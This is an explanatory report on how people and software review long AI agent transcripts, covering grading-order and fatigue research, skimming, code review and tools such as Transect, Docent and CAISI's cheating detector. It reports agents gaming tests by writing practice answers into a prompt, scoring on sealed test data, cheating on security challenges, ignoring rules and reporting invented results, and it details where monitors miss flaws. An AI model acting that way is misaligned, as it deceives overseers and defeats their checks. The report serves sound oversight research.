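The best test of whether grading order affects marks comes from Canvas, which sorts submissions by surname unless the grader changes the setting. A surname has nothing to do with the quality of an essay. Students late in the alphabet did worse when graders worked from A to Z than when the order was roughly random, and students early in the alphabet did worse when graders worked from Z to A. The size of the effect is unclear. The paper's text gives the loss for surnames from U to Z as 0.15 standard deviations,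 but the axis of the corresponding chart stops at 0.02. KQED's *How the First Letter of Your Last Name Can Affect Your Grades* gives the gap between the two ends of the alphabet as 0.6 points out of 100. That would equal 0.15 standard deviations only if marks on an assignment had a standard deviation of about four points, so the chart's smaller scale seems more plausible.

Lower marks don't necessarily mean worse grading, since graders might get better at spotting mistakes. Pei and colleagues argue that grading quality fell, citing the fact that students requested regrades more often when their work came late in the pile, even allowing for the mark. The increase was about 0.3 percentage points between the first and last positions. However, the study took each submission's position from the time its grade was last changed. A successful regrade request would therefore move a submission towards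 the end of the pile, which may have produced some of the association.

The study also does not establish that fatigue was the cause. KQED mentions that graders may become stricter to make up for a run of high marks, or may be too generous at first and more accurate later. Earlier research on order is less consistent. Pei and colleagues cite an exam-grading study by Goldbach and colleagues that found no significant link between order and score, and a crowdsourcing experiment by Wang and Pananjady in which the effect of position varied from item to item. They attribute the difference to the smaller samples in earlier work. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would be hard to detect in one course, and just as hard to detect when a few reviewers grade a few transcripts.

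### When the order of cases imitates fatigue

The best-known claim that tired experts decide differently comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges on 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none at the end.

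Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges who have made many decisions in a row fall back on the easiest one, leaving the prisoner's situation as it is. Refusals did take less effort. They averaged 5.2 minutes, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written verdicts were about half as long. This explanation requires that cases late in a session were no weaker than the early ones. Danziger and colleagues argued that the order of cases depended on when lawyers arrived, that judges learned the details of a case only when it began, and that the severity of crimes and similar features did not vary with the timing of breaks.

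Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed hearing participants and concluded that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In the critics' data, prisoners without a lawyer won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. If every session put the prisoners with lawyers first, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15% without any judge getting tired. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for having a lawyer, but Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they did not report whether the decline was as large as before.

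Glöckner also showed that the way judges time their breaks can make the rate of favourable rulings fall during a session. He simulated a judge who never tires, hears cases in random order and grants 36% of requests. The judge has about an hour per session and won't start a case that seems likely to run over. With five minutes left, 46% of the refusals are short enough to fit, but only 12% of the favourable rulings are, so about 13% of the cases that fit end favourably, instead of 36%. The longer cases move to the start of the next session and raise the success rate there. The simulated curve looked much like the real one, though it started lower, at about 45%.

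The simulation assumes that judges can roughly guess how long the next case will take, which Danziger and colleagues deny. Even without that assumption, it produced a decline of about 15 percentage points when neighbouring rulings were slightly correlated and the last 5% of rulings in each session were dropped, as they were in Danziger and colleagues' graph. Glöckner accepts that neither version of the simulation fully explains the results, especially the high success rate first thing in the morning. But the original drop was about eight times as large as the upper estimate he cites from a meta-analysis of mental depletion, and a replication by 23 laboratories found almost no depletion effect. Fatigue may still have had a small effect on the judges, but it is hard to believe that fatigue alone caused a fall from 65% to nearly zero.

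Plotting a reviewer's grades against position in a transcript would raise the same problem, because an agent's decisions don't come in random order. Planning comes early and writing up comes late. In the shadow evaluations, the agents increasingly ignored explicit rules as their runs went on, so a reviewer who graded the last day more harshly than the first might have been right. Grades given around breaks could also mislead. If a reviewer with ten minutes before lunch grades a few routine steps and saves a difficult choice of method for the afternoon, the last grades before lunch will contain few objections however alert the reviewer is. To separate the agent's decline from the reviewer's, several people would have to grade the same decision at different points in their sittings, as the two experts did with the reversed mammogram batches.

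### What the effects would look like in grades of agent decisions

| What changed | Field evidence | Possible sign in a transcript review |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | More missed fractures after a workday; a small loss or none during a mammogram session | Nobody comments on a warning that the script skipped part of the test data |
| False alarms | Fewer during a mammogram session | Fewer objections to sound decisions |
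| Speed | Faster during a mammogram session; slower after a workday | Less time per decision, or more time with no gain in accuracy |
| Severity | Lower marks later in a pile | The same shortcut costs the agent more points on page 900 than on page 9 |
| Consistency | More regrade requests later in a pile, with doubts about the measure | Similar decisions get different grades for no stated reason |

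As they went on, mammogram readers flagged fewer problems, while university graders gave lower marks. In a transcript review, whether reviewers become more lenient or harsher may depend on what the form asks for. Reviewers who have to flag and justify each flaw can save effort by flagging less. Scoring every decision from 1 to 10 takes no more effort when the scores are harsh, and scores may also drift as earlier decisions change a reviewer's idea of what deserves a 5. If a form asks for both, reviewers could flag fewer flaws and give lower scores in the same session, and averaging the two measures would hide both changes.

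The mammogram results also understate the risk when transcript reviewers become less willing to object. Few of the women whom experts stopped recalling would have had cancer. If a fifth of an agent's consequential decisions are flawed, a much larger share of the doubtful ones will be real mistakes, and a reviewer who starts accepting doubtful decisions will miss more of them.

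## What reviewers skip when they skim

Most reviewers of long transcripts skim, reading selected parts quickly and skipping the rest. Psychologists have studied how people choose those parts in ordinary text, and software engineers have measured what code reviewers miss. The direct evidence on people who read agent transcripts comes from interviews and a survey.

### When readers leave a passage

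Pirolli and Card's information-foraging theory (1999) compares a person looking for information to an animal looking for food. The food is in patches, and as the animal eats through one, it eventually does better to move on to another. For a reader, a patch might be a page, a paragraph or a tool result.

A theorem from biology, Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976), gives the best moment to leave. Let g(t) be the value a reader has gained after spending time t in a passage, and τ the time it takes to reach the next one. If all passages are alike and each yields less and less as reading goes on, the reader gains most overall by leaving when

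g′(t) = g(t) ÷ (t + τ).

The left side is the rate of gain at that moment, and the right side is the average rate including travel time. If gain grows with the square root of time, so that four minutes of reading yield twice as much as one, the best length of stay equals the travel time, τ. A reader who needs ten seconds to reach the next passage should therefore spend ten seconds on the current one.

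*Text Skimming* (Duggan and Payne, 2009) proposes that readers follow a simple rule called satisficing, or settling for what is good enough. The reader starts a passage, keeps a rough sense of how much they are learning, and skips to the next passage when the rate falls below a threshold. The threshold is higher when they have less time. In a related experiment, people made words from sets of letters and could switch to a new set at any time. Most of their switches fitted a rule in which finding a word raises the estimate of what is left in the set, and time spent without finding one lowers it.

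Satisficing works only if the beginning of a passage is a good guide to the rest. Article writers help by putting important points first, but tool output comes in whatever order the program produced it. In the invented transcript, the warning about skipped rows comes after 1,203 lines, and a satisficing reader would have stopped reading long before then.

The effort needed to reach a text also affects how people read it. Duggan and Payne found in 2001 that people who had to click a button to see a page of instructions read more on each visit than people who could see the text all the time. By the same logic, reviewers would make shorter visits to each part of a transcript on one scrolling page, and fewer but longer visits to a sub-agent's record that takes several clicks to open. Nobody seems to have tested this on transcripts.

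### What skimmers remember

Early experiments gave little evidence that skimming works. In Masson (1982), people read texts of 400 to 1,000 words at different speeds and then judged whether statements agreed with what they had read. As they read faster, their sensitivity (d′) fell by about the same amount for important points, minor details and inferences. Carver (1984) found a similar result with 100-word passages.

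Duggan and Payne suspected that such short texts left readers too little to choose from. They gave 32 students two *Scientific American* articles of just over 3,000 words, each divided into 11 pages, and a little over five minutes per article. The students skimmed one article in full and read the other at normal speed, but could see only its first or second half. They then judged 54 statements about each whole article as true or false. The table gives their average d′.

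| Type of statement | Skimmed the whole article | Read half at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 1.67 | 1.13 |
| Unimportant | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Inference | 1.38 | 1.21 |

Only the difference for important statements was statistically significant. The inference statements required some reasoning, such as using figures on twins and other siblings to decide whether the environment alone explains why identical twins have similar rates of ADHD.

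Skimming brought no reliable gain on details or inferences, and grading an agent's decisions depends heavily on both. A reviewer who has skimmed a transcript may therefore describe the run well but be unable to judge whether a particular choice was sound. Experts might choose what to read better than these students did. In an earlier experiment with four texts about the heart, readers who knew more about the subject spent more of their time on the harder texts, with only the content to guide them.

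It isn't clear how the students gained their advantage on important points. In a second experiment, Duggan and Payne compared skimmers with students who could see only the first half, or only the second half, of every paragraph. The skimmers did not do significantly better, which suggests that they gained mainly by spreading their reading over the whole article. However, in *Skim reading by satisficing* (2011), Duggan and Payne reanalysed the eye movements from that experiment and concluded that skimmers did direct their attention to the most important information, and that this improved their test results. The difference matters for transcripts because sampling a little of everything can convey the gist of an article whose paragraphs all support the same few ideas, but it will usually miss a bad choice that appears in a single line.

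The eye tracking also showed that skimmers strongly favored beginnings. They spent more time per word on the first half of each paragraph than on the second, and more on paragraphs near the top of the page. They read early pages more slowly than late ones. Nearly all went through the pages in order, and on average they went back to a page only once or twice.

Skimmers might have had trouble going back to important passages. When Duggan and Payne showed them important sentences from the article in the first experiment, the skimmers picked the right page 22% of the time, about as often as the students who had read half (23%). Skimmers also answered "true" more often, to both true and false statements. Reviewers with the same tendency would be too ready to accept an agent's description of its own work. But the bias appeared in only two of the four experiments, and the comparison group knew that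 half the article was missing, which may have made them cautious.

### How researchers review their agents' work

For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used AI agents daily or almost daily. The participants' agent runs lasted from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours, and most participants spent between half an hour and three hours making sense of a run.

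All 12 researchers struggled to reconstruct what the agent had decided and why. One described silent choices as "forks in the road" where the agent could have made five different decisions and picked one as a matter of taste. Another had seen an agent discard promising hypotheses without any visible reasoning. A third checked that the agent had followed the plan and only later found an implementation error that affected the result. One researcher found by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. In another run, an incorrect if-statement invalidated the experiment, and the researcher caught it only because they knew the field well enough to suspect the result.

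People found these mistakes by luck or because something looked implausible. An equally serious mistake with a believable result would have given them no reason to look, so the interviews can't show how many others went unnoticed.

Suh and colleagues also surveyed the 14 researchers who took part in a later test of their software. Respondents could name several habits:

| Usual way of reviewing a run's outputs | Researchers (of 14) |
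|---|---|
| Skim, and prioritise what looks important | 13 |
| Ask the agent follow-up questions | 12 |
| Compare the results with the original goal | 7 |
| Read from beginning to end | 2 |
| Ask a colleague to check | 1 |

Seven respondents said their agents typically produced too much to review completely. Across all respondents, the median rating for how well they usually understood why an agent had made its decisions was 5 out of 7, though six gave 3 or less.

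These are self-reports, and they concern outputs such as reports and files more than the transcript. The respondents were also reviewing work they had commissioned for their own research. Someone whose only job is to grade the run might read more carefully, but would know less about what the user wanted from it. Follow-up questions are also limited because, as Suh and colleagues point out, they help when the researcher already knows what to look for. Few people would think to ask whether the agent had cut the sample to 20.

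### Position and speed in code review

The evidence from code review is firmer, because researchers can plant a defect and count how many reviewers find it. Review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from 138 Java projects in *First Come First Served* (2022). They found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after accounting for the amount of changed code, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test.

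Later files might have fewer problems, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review five short files, with one defect in the first file and a different one in the last. For some participants, they swapped the two files. One defect was a condition that left out a group of customers who should get a discount according to the documentation. The other was a missing "break" statement, which let the program run on into code meant for a different case.

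| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Condition leaves out a case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Participants' odds of finding the faulty condition were 64% lower when it was in the last file. They also found the missing "break" less often when it came last, but that difference was not statistically significant. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09 minutes. More than 70% said that the position of the defects had not affected them, so asking reviewers is a poor way to find out whether order matters. The five files came to only about 250 lines, far less than a reviewer of an agent run would face.

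It is harder to tell whether position affects the quality of real software. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) studied 330,343 pull requests and found that the proportion of files needing a bug fix soon afterwards rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in position 30. Order may not be the cause, since only very large changes have a thirtieth file. The measure is also loose because it counts any file that appeared in a bug-fixing commit in the next pull request, which helps to explain why the rate is above half even for files in first position.

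The result on the size of a change seems more relevant to long transcripts. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would cut the odds by about 60%. Files that later needed a fix had received slightly more comments than the others, so a reviewer may comment heavily on a passage and still miss what is wrong with it.

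In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009), reading speed also affected how many defects developers removed, even after allowing for their ability. The study covered two sets of programs, 371 and 246, by developers following the Personal Software Process, a method for recording and reviewing one's own work. Developers who kept to the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or less found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which uses data from courses in the same method, gives a lower figure for design reviews, 53%.

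At 200 lines an hour, or one line every 18 seconds, a reviewer would need 25 hours to read 5,000 lines of agent-written code and might still miss almost half of the defects. The comparison is loose because these developers were checking their own programs. They already understood the code, but they may also have been blind to their own mistakes.

### When the evidence is in several places

A reviewer judging the choice to stop after two repeats in the invented transcript needs to read the rule in entry 1, the reasoning in entry 212 and any compaction summary between them. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of reading each of three such passages, independently of the others, the chance of reading all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

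| Chance of reading each passage | Chance of reading both of two | Chance of reading all of three |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% |

When a decision depends on three passages, a reviewer needs a 96.5% chance of reading each one to have a 90% chance of reading all three. The share of a transcript that a reviewer reads can therefore be much larger than the share of decisions for which they see all the evidence. If 100 decisions each depend on three passages, a reviewer who reads 30% of the text would see all the evidence for about 3 decisions, part of it for 63, and none for 34. The 63 are a particular problem because the reviewer has seen enough to give a grade and may not realise that anything is missing.

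In practice, nearly everyone reads the task instruction, and reviewers tend to read neighbouring passages together, so the chances of reading each passage aren't independent. Links between passages make an even bigger difference. Suppose the decision links to the other two passages, and a reviewer who reaches the decision opens each one they haven't read 80% of the time. That reviewer's chance of reading each linked passage is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, and the overall chance of reading all three passages rises to 0.3 × 0.86 × 0.86, or 22%. If the links work in every direction, so the reviewer can start from any of the three, it rises to 46%. It can't exceed 66%, because the reviewer still has to find at least one of the passages without a link.

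Reading one passage can also make a reviewer less likely to read another. Someone who thinks a sub-agent's report answers the question will probably not open the sub-agent's record.

Two more of Duggan and Payne's experiments suggest that the benefit of skimming depends on how pages are linked. They arranged the articles like a small website, with a home page, topic pages and pages below those. When students could move only up and down between levels, skimming was no better than reading half of the article, even for important statements (d′ of 1.19 against 1.22). When another group could also move between pages within a topic and on to the next topic, the advantage returned (1.44 against 1.05). A transcript may resemble the more restrictive layout if the reviewer has to go back to the orchestrator's log before opening each sub-agent's record.

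Even with the extra links, skimming did not reliably improve performance on inference statements. A reader can visit all the right pages without connecting the information on them. Fregnan and colleagues cite a code-review experiment by Baum and colleagues in which working memory was associated with finding defects spread over several places, but only weakly associated with finding other defects.

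### The decisions most exposed to skimming

Skimmers can miss important early decisions, even though they spend the most time on beginnings. A reviewer who starts at the beginning doesn't yet know which choices will matter, and Duggan and Payne's readers seldom went back. Reviewers who start from the outputs, as many of the surveyed researchers seem to, may never reach the early part of the run. In the shadow evaluations, the Personas agent settled on its method five hours into a six-day run. A reviewer who skimmed past that choice would have spent the rest of the transcript checking how well the agent carried out the method.

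Abandoned options are easy to miss because the final paper need not mention them. The runs that Suh and colleagues used in their study lasted 84 minutes on average, and the agent put off about 22 options per run and ruled out another six. The ordinary log recorded these choices, but participants often missed them there. The rest of a run may look competent even if the agent dropped the best idea for a poor reason.

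Small parameter choices are easy to miss when skimming. A sample limit of 20 is one number in one line of code, and it looks much like the harmless settings around it. The line may also be in the middle of a long file, where a reader who decides what to read from the opening of each passage is unlikely to see it.

A step the agent never took leaves no passage to find, so reviewers can notice that a check is missing only if they already expect it. Even then, reviewers who read only part of the transcript can't be sure whether the agent omitted the check or they skipped the passage containing it. Suppose agents run a certain check in half of all runs, and it appears in one passage. A reviewer who has read a random 30% of the transcript without seeing the check should still think it 41% likely that the agent ran it, since 0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 0.41. Marking the agent down would be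 unfair about two times in five, while not marking it down would excuse a real omission about three times in five.

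## Timelines, labels and search in transcript viewers

Someone skimming a raw log decides what to read mostly by where a passage is and how it begins, and neither is a good guide to where an agent made its important choices. Transcript viewers offer timelines that show when the agent's activity changed, labels that sort passages by kind, and searches that lead straight to a word or a behaviour. These features affect which passages a reviewer opens, so a mistake in the software can hide a bad decision as easily as a long page of output can.

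### One transcript in five stages

Transect turns a finished run into a report organised around a timeline. Pilditch and colleagues built it at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) with the company Meridian Labs. It works in five stages, which the invented transcript about filtering training data can illustrate.

The first stage, ingest, converts the log to a standard format and numbers the agent's outputs as turns. Tool results don't get their own turns. The timeline's horizontal axis shows the numbered turns in order but not how long each one took, so a forty-minute training job can take up no more room than a one-second command.

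The second stage, select, chooses which attempt at the task to analyse. If there are several and the user doesn't pick one, Transect takes the earliest successful attempt. That default could give a reviewer too good an impression of the agent.

In the third stage, scan, programs called scanners go through the transcript. Structural scanners extract facts already in the log, such as token counts, messages from human operators and context compactions. Judged scanners use a language model to classify the agent's activity into categories the user defined beforehand. One built-in judged scanner divides the run into phases, and another labels each sub-agent by its role.

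By default, both judged scanners read very little of the text. For each turn, the phase scanner gets up to 300 characters each of the agent's message and its recorded reasoning, short excerpts of any instructions to sub-agents, and the names of the tools. It does not get the tools' results. The sub-agent scanner reads what the orchestrator asked for, which may differ from what the sub-agent did. An experimental setting adds a digest of the sub-agent's activity.

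The fourth stage, store, saves the results in tables, and the fifth, render, builds the report from them. Reviewers can open a card for each phase, with a short summary by a language model and excerpts from the transcript, and follow links to the full text. Rebuilding the report doesn't call the models again, so two reviewers can argue about the same set of labels.

Here is roughly what the default timeline would show for the four problems in the invented run:

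| Problem | On the timeline |
|---|---|
| Entry 212: two repeats instead of five | A phase label such as "running experiments" |
| Entry 214: warning about skipped rows | Nothing |
| Entry 216: report based on fifty invented rows | A sub-agent with the label "testing the filter" |
| Entry 217: compaction drops the rule about repeats | A compaction marker |

Only the compaction marker would give the reviewer a reason to look more closely. A custom structural scanner could also catch the warning just by searching tool results for the word "skipped", but someone would have to think of writing it.

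### What the labels showed in a real run

Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on one run from the shadow evaluations, in which an agent worked on the TabPFN question. The agent was Claude Opus 4.7, while the graded runs used Opus 4.8, so the findings may not apply to the graded paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, but the breakdown by activity adds up to 14.5 million because it also counts text newly added to the agents' input.

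A custom judged scanner labelled each of the orchestrator's 580 outputs as one of ten research activities or "other". The labelling model was also Opus 4.7. It made five separate passes, reading each output in full along with up to three outputs before and after it, and the final label was the most frequent of the five.

The resulting timeline starts with a long stretch of setting up tools and permissions, with frequent messages from the human operator. In the middle, the agent alternates between building benchmarks, running detectors on them and trying to disprove its own claims. The last part is mostly drafting and self-review. Those two activities took 10.7 million of the 14.5 million tokens, nearly all of them in sub-agents. Developing ideas for a solution took about 22,000 tokens, or 0.15%.

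| Research activity | Outputs (of 580) |
|---|---|
| Reflecting | 56 |
| Evidence interpretation | 27 |
| Hypothesising | 2 |
| Analysis design | 0 |

Someone reading the log in order would find it hard to notice that the agent rarely came up with hypotheses, because no single passage shows it. A count over the whole run does, but the count is only accurate if the labels are, and the scanner appears to have missed a hypothesis. Both outputs labelled "hypothesising" come when the orchestrator plans to derive theoretical results for a detector it had already proposed, presumably in an earlier output with a different label.

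Pilditch and colleagues call a missing label weak evidence that the activity was absent. The scanner had to choose one main label for each output, so if the agent suggested an idea and then started coding it, the output might count only as research engineering. If the agent formed hypotheses in 20 outputs, nearly always while doing something else, the scanner might label only 2 of them. The count would be the same for an agent that formed hypotheses in only 2 outputs and had both labelled. Some of the agent's reasoning may also be missing from the log.

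### Why consistent labels can be wrong

All five passes gave the same research label to 474 of the 580 outputs (81.7%). They agreed on 476 for a second set of labels specific to the TabPFN task. Transect draws a grey strip under the labels that gets darker where the passes disagree. It compares all ten pairs of passes, so when one pass differs from four that agree, four of the ten pairs disagree. Reflecting and evidence interpretation were among the less stable labels, so a reviewer might want to check those first.

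Agreement between passes shows that the labels are repeatable, but not that they are right. If each pass made mistakes independently and was wrong 10% of the time, all five would be wrong about the same output once in 100,000 outputs. But the passes used the same model, definitions and text, so if the definitions separated two categories badly, all five would make the same mistakes.

Using several different models would expose some of these mistakes, though different models can share errors. Transect also lets users replace the built-in scanners' category names with neutral codes, while keeping the definitions, to see whether the judge was responding to the name alone. Only a comparison with labels that human experts assigned independently would measure accuracy, and Pilditch and colleagues had no such labels for this run.

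### Facts that need no labels

Some of the more useful results in the case study came from checks that don't depend on a model's judgement. Pilditch and colleagues looked up the references in the agent's paper and the original human paper in three public registries.

| References | Agent's paper | Human paper |
|---|---|---|
| Found in a registry | 20 | 60 |
| Title match only | 8 | 5 |
| Unconfirmed | 18 | 4 |
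| Total | 46 | 69 |

A reference that isn't in a registry may still be real, but a reviewer could check 18 doubtful references in an hour or two.

Another scanner traced the files that agents shared and found 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written. Two-thirds of these cases involved the folder with the paper. A reviewer can use these records to follow work from one agent to another. For example, one sub-agent was told to fix five major and four minor problems from a review of the draft, and the records show that it opened the review. The reviewer would have to check the sub-agent's later edits to see whether it fixed the problems.

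Events that are close together on a timeline can suggest a connection that isn't there. Pilditch and colleagues found that the agent began a new phase within three steps of receiving 18 of the operator's 57 messages (32%), but they warn that this doesn't show that the messages caused the changes. The run had 129 phases in 580 outputs, so if the changes had been scattered at random, about half of the messages would have been followed by one within three steps. The actual share may be lower because most of the messages came while the agent was sorting out permissions and not changing direction much.

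Nobody has yet measured whether reviewers who use Transect save time, find more bad decisions or give different grades. Transect may be a later version of Automated Information Triage, an interface described in the abstract of *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML. Both combine transcript scanners, narratives of the run and links to the source, and both use an AI research case study. But neither the abstract nor the Transect paper mentions the other, so the connection is unconfirmed.

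### A test of looking things up

A viewer can also help by laying out the transcript better. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight people. They compared their program, also called AgentGUI, with Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the agent that produced the runs. AgentGUI displays reasoning, tool calls and tool results as visually distinct items and charts how long the agent spent on each activity. Hermes Dashboard contains the same kinds of information in a plainer layout.

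Each participant answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI and a similar number about a run on a different task in the Dashboard. Half started with AgentGUI.

| | AgentGUI | Hermes Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 90 seconds | 145 seconds |
| Correct answers | 93% | 80% |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.023 for time and 0.031 for accuracy). The speed improvement was most consistent for questions about how the agent had spent its time, which every participant answered faster with AgentGUI (p = 0.008, the lowest value the test can give with eight people). The accuracy result is less secure because one participant scored only 50% with the Dashboard, while the other seven averaged about 84%.

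Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI. These self-reports are the study's closest measure of fatigue, but participants spent well under an hour on average with each viewer, so the study can't show what would happen over several days.

The quiz only tested whether people could find facts, such as which files the agent had produced, and it told them where in the viewer to look. A reviewer of a real run also has to decide what to look for. The runs in the quiz were also short, at 19 to 40 minutes.

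The transcripts contained some decisions worth judging. In one run, the agent had to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. It broke its instructions by writing the answers to the practice questions into the prompt, and scored 100% on those questions but only 42% on the test. In another, it scored itself twice on test data that should have stayed sealed. The study doesn't show whether people with the better viewer would have been more likely to object to these decisions, or only quicker to find the relevant lines.

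Even so, faster lookup would help someone grading a long run. A grader who had to look up 300 facts and saved 55 seconds on each would save more than four and a half hours.

### Searching for a behaviour

Search is most useful when evidence is spread across a transcript. In the invented run, a search for "repeat" would find both the rule in entry 1 and the agent's choice in entry 212, so a reviewer could see the mistake at once. But people search for what they already suspect, and a reviewer who doesn't suspect missing data has no reason to search for "skipped". A search for "warning" might return hundreds of harmless lines. No search will find the agent's decision to ignore the warning, because the agent didn't write it down.

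Transcripts can also express the same thing in more ways than the person searching expects. Dubois and colleagues give an example from Inspect Scout, the open-source transcript analysis tool on which Transect is built. They wanted to know why agents had done badly on a set of computer-security challenges, and reading a few transcripts suggested that some agents were refusing. They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" and found a few cases. When they checked by hand, they found other agents that had refused without using any of these words.

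They then wrote a scanner that used a language model to sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to a complete refusal. The first version needed clearer instructions because it sometimes continued the security task itself instead of classifying the transcript. Model-based scanners also sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues recommend making them cite the relevant passage, which reduces these false reports and makes the rest easier to check.

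Docent, a tool from Transluce, can search many transcripts for a behaviour that the user describes in ordinary language. A model reads each transcript to look for it. In an early demonstration, Docent found that agents on a security test called InterCode were trying to use software packages that weren't installed. Adding the packages raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o solved from 68.6% to 78%.

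Docent can also group the results, for example by sorting failures by cause. Transluce now recommends doing this with an "analysis plan", a series of steps that the user can inspect. A first step might select 100 runs, a second might have a model check each run for attempts to open missing files, and a third might have a model group the 100 answers by cause. The third step receives only the answers, so details left out in the second step can't affect the groups. It also can't cite the original transcripts, so a reviewer checking a group has to go back through the second step to find the passages behind it.

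The same tool can answer broader questions, such as why one version of a model does worse than another. A coding agent writes the plan, runs it and returns a report with citations. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents can misread the data or pick examples that support a misleading story, and that these mistakes don't show in the final report. That was one reason for making the steps visible. In the demonstration, a plan looked for cheating in 200 coding runs, all counted as successful by the benchmark. That makes sense for checking a score, but the results don't cover cheating in failed runs.

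These tools mostly compare many runs, but someone grading a research agent may have a single enormous one. A model can't take in 13 million tokens at once, so the software has to split the transcript into pieces. If entries 1 and 212 are in different pieces, the model has no advantage over a human who reads only one of them. Adding the task instructions to every piece would solve this case, but it wouldn't help when the other half of the evidence is a result from the previous day.

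### Checking a scanner against people

Users need to know how often a scanner is wrong before they rely on it. Dubois and colleagues recommend running the scanner, having people label a sample that includes every category and some uncertain cases, and comparing their labels with the scanner's. The labellers should not see the scanner's answers first. One careful person may be enough for a factual question, such as whether a tool call failed. Questions of judgement need several labellers, because people will often disagree about them.

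The sample should also include passages that the scanner did not flag. Suppose a scanner flags 40 of 1,000 decisions as flawed. An expert checks all 40 and agrees with 30, then checks a random 100 of the other 960 and finds 2 more flawed decisions. At that rate, the 960 would include about 19 flawed decisions.

| | Flawed | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 10 |
| Not flagged (estimated) | 19 | 941 |

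Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Recall is the share of flawed decisions that the scanner flagged, here 30 of 49, or 61%. An expert who had checked only the flags would have known the precision but not the recall. The recall estimate is very rough because the sample of 100 contained only 2 flawed decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed flaws runs from about 2 to 68, so recall could be anywhere from 31% to 93%.

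The refusal scanner did extremely well in its own validation. On 400 samples, it had an F1 score of 0.998 for whether the agent had refused at all, and it chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It is 1 for a perfect scanner and would be 0.67 in the example above. It isn't clear which model produced this score, because the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner model but reports the result for Sonnet 4. One researcher supplied the human labels. The team also changed a definition after seeing the validation results and tested the new version on the same samples, which could make it look better than it would on new transcripts.

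Refusing a task is fairly easy to recognise, but experts may disagree about whether an agent gave up an idea too early. The shadow evaluations paper reports a similar disagreement among its authors about whether their agents lacked creativity. A scanner can't agree with human graders more reliably than they agree with each other, so validating it may show that the category itself is unclear.

### CAISI's search for cheating

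The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, had more transcripts than its staff could read. It wanted to find cheating, such as agents looking up the answers to security challenges on the internet. CAISI warns in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. If agents cheat in 1% of runs, someone who reads 50 random transcripts has a 61% chance of seeing no cheating.

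CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system the agency built. Three language models read each transcript, using a list of known ways to cheat, examples of what does and doesn't count, and an "other" category. For anything they report, they give a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person can check it. CAISI counts a case if the models' average confidence is at least 5.

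Averaging reduces the effect of one model's false alarm, but it can also remove a correct report that only one model made. If models that flagged nothing count as zero, a case flagged by only one of the three models, with a confidence of 9, averages 3 and falls below the threshold. A reviewer who wants to find rare mistakes might do better to look at the cases where the models disagree, as CAISI did while developing the system.

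At that stage, CAISI deliberately used "overzealous" models that flagged too much, and had people sort through the results. In signal detection terms, the models had a low criterion. This approach misses fewer cases and is sensible if people have time to check the flags. But people who see mostly false alarms may start to require more evidence before accepting a flag, and so dismiss real problems.

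The models also became much better at recognising unintended solutions when CAISI gave them the intended ones. This is harder for open-ended research, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. In a shadow evaluation, the original human paper could serve as a guide, but a model might then flag every departure from it, including good ideas the humans didn't have. Clearer rules in the agents' instructions also reduced false alarms, which should work for research too. A rule such as "repeat each test at least five times" is much easier to check than a general demand for careful work.

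CAISI doesn't report error rates for its system. Its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* says the agency contributed to the paper by Dubois and colleagues, so its experience isn't fully independent of their advice.

### How well models find errors by themselves

Finding a known behaviour is easier than finding whatever is wrong with a run. TRAIL, a 2025 test by Deshpande and colleagues, measures how well language models find the errors in raw records of agent runs. Zhao and colleagues cite it as evidence that leading models locate only a small fraction of them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones may do better, but the result still contrasts with the refusal scanner's almost perfect scores on a task with four carefully defined categories.

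The shadow evaluations provide more recent but informal evidence. The orchestrators caught all five invented or misreported results that the analysts knew about.

Models probably become less reliable as transcripts get longer, because they often overlook material in the middle of a long text. Dubois and colleagues list the size of this decline as an open question.

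## Decision trees and evidence graphs

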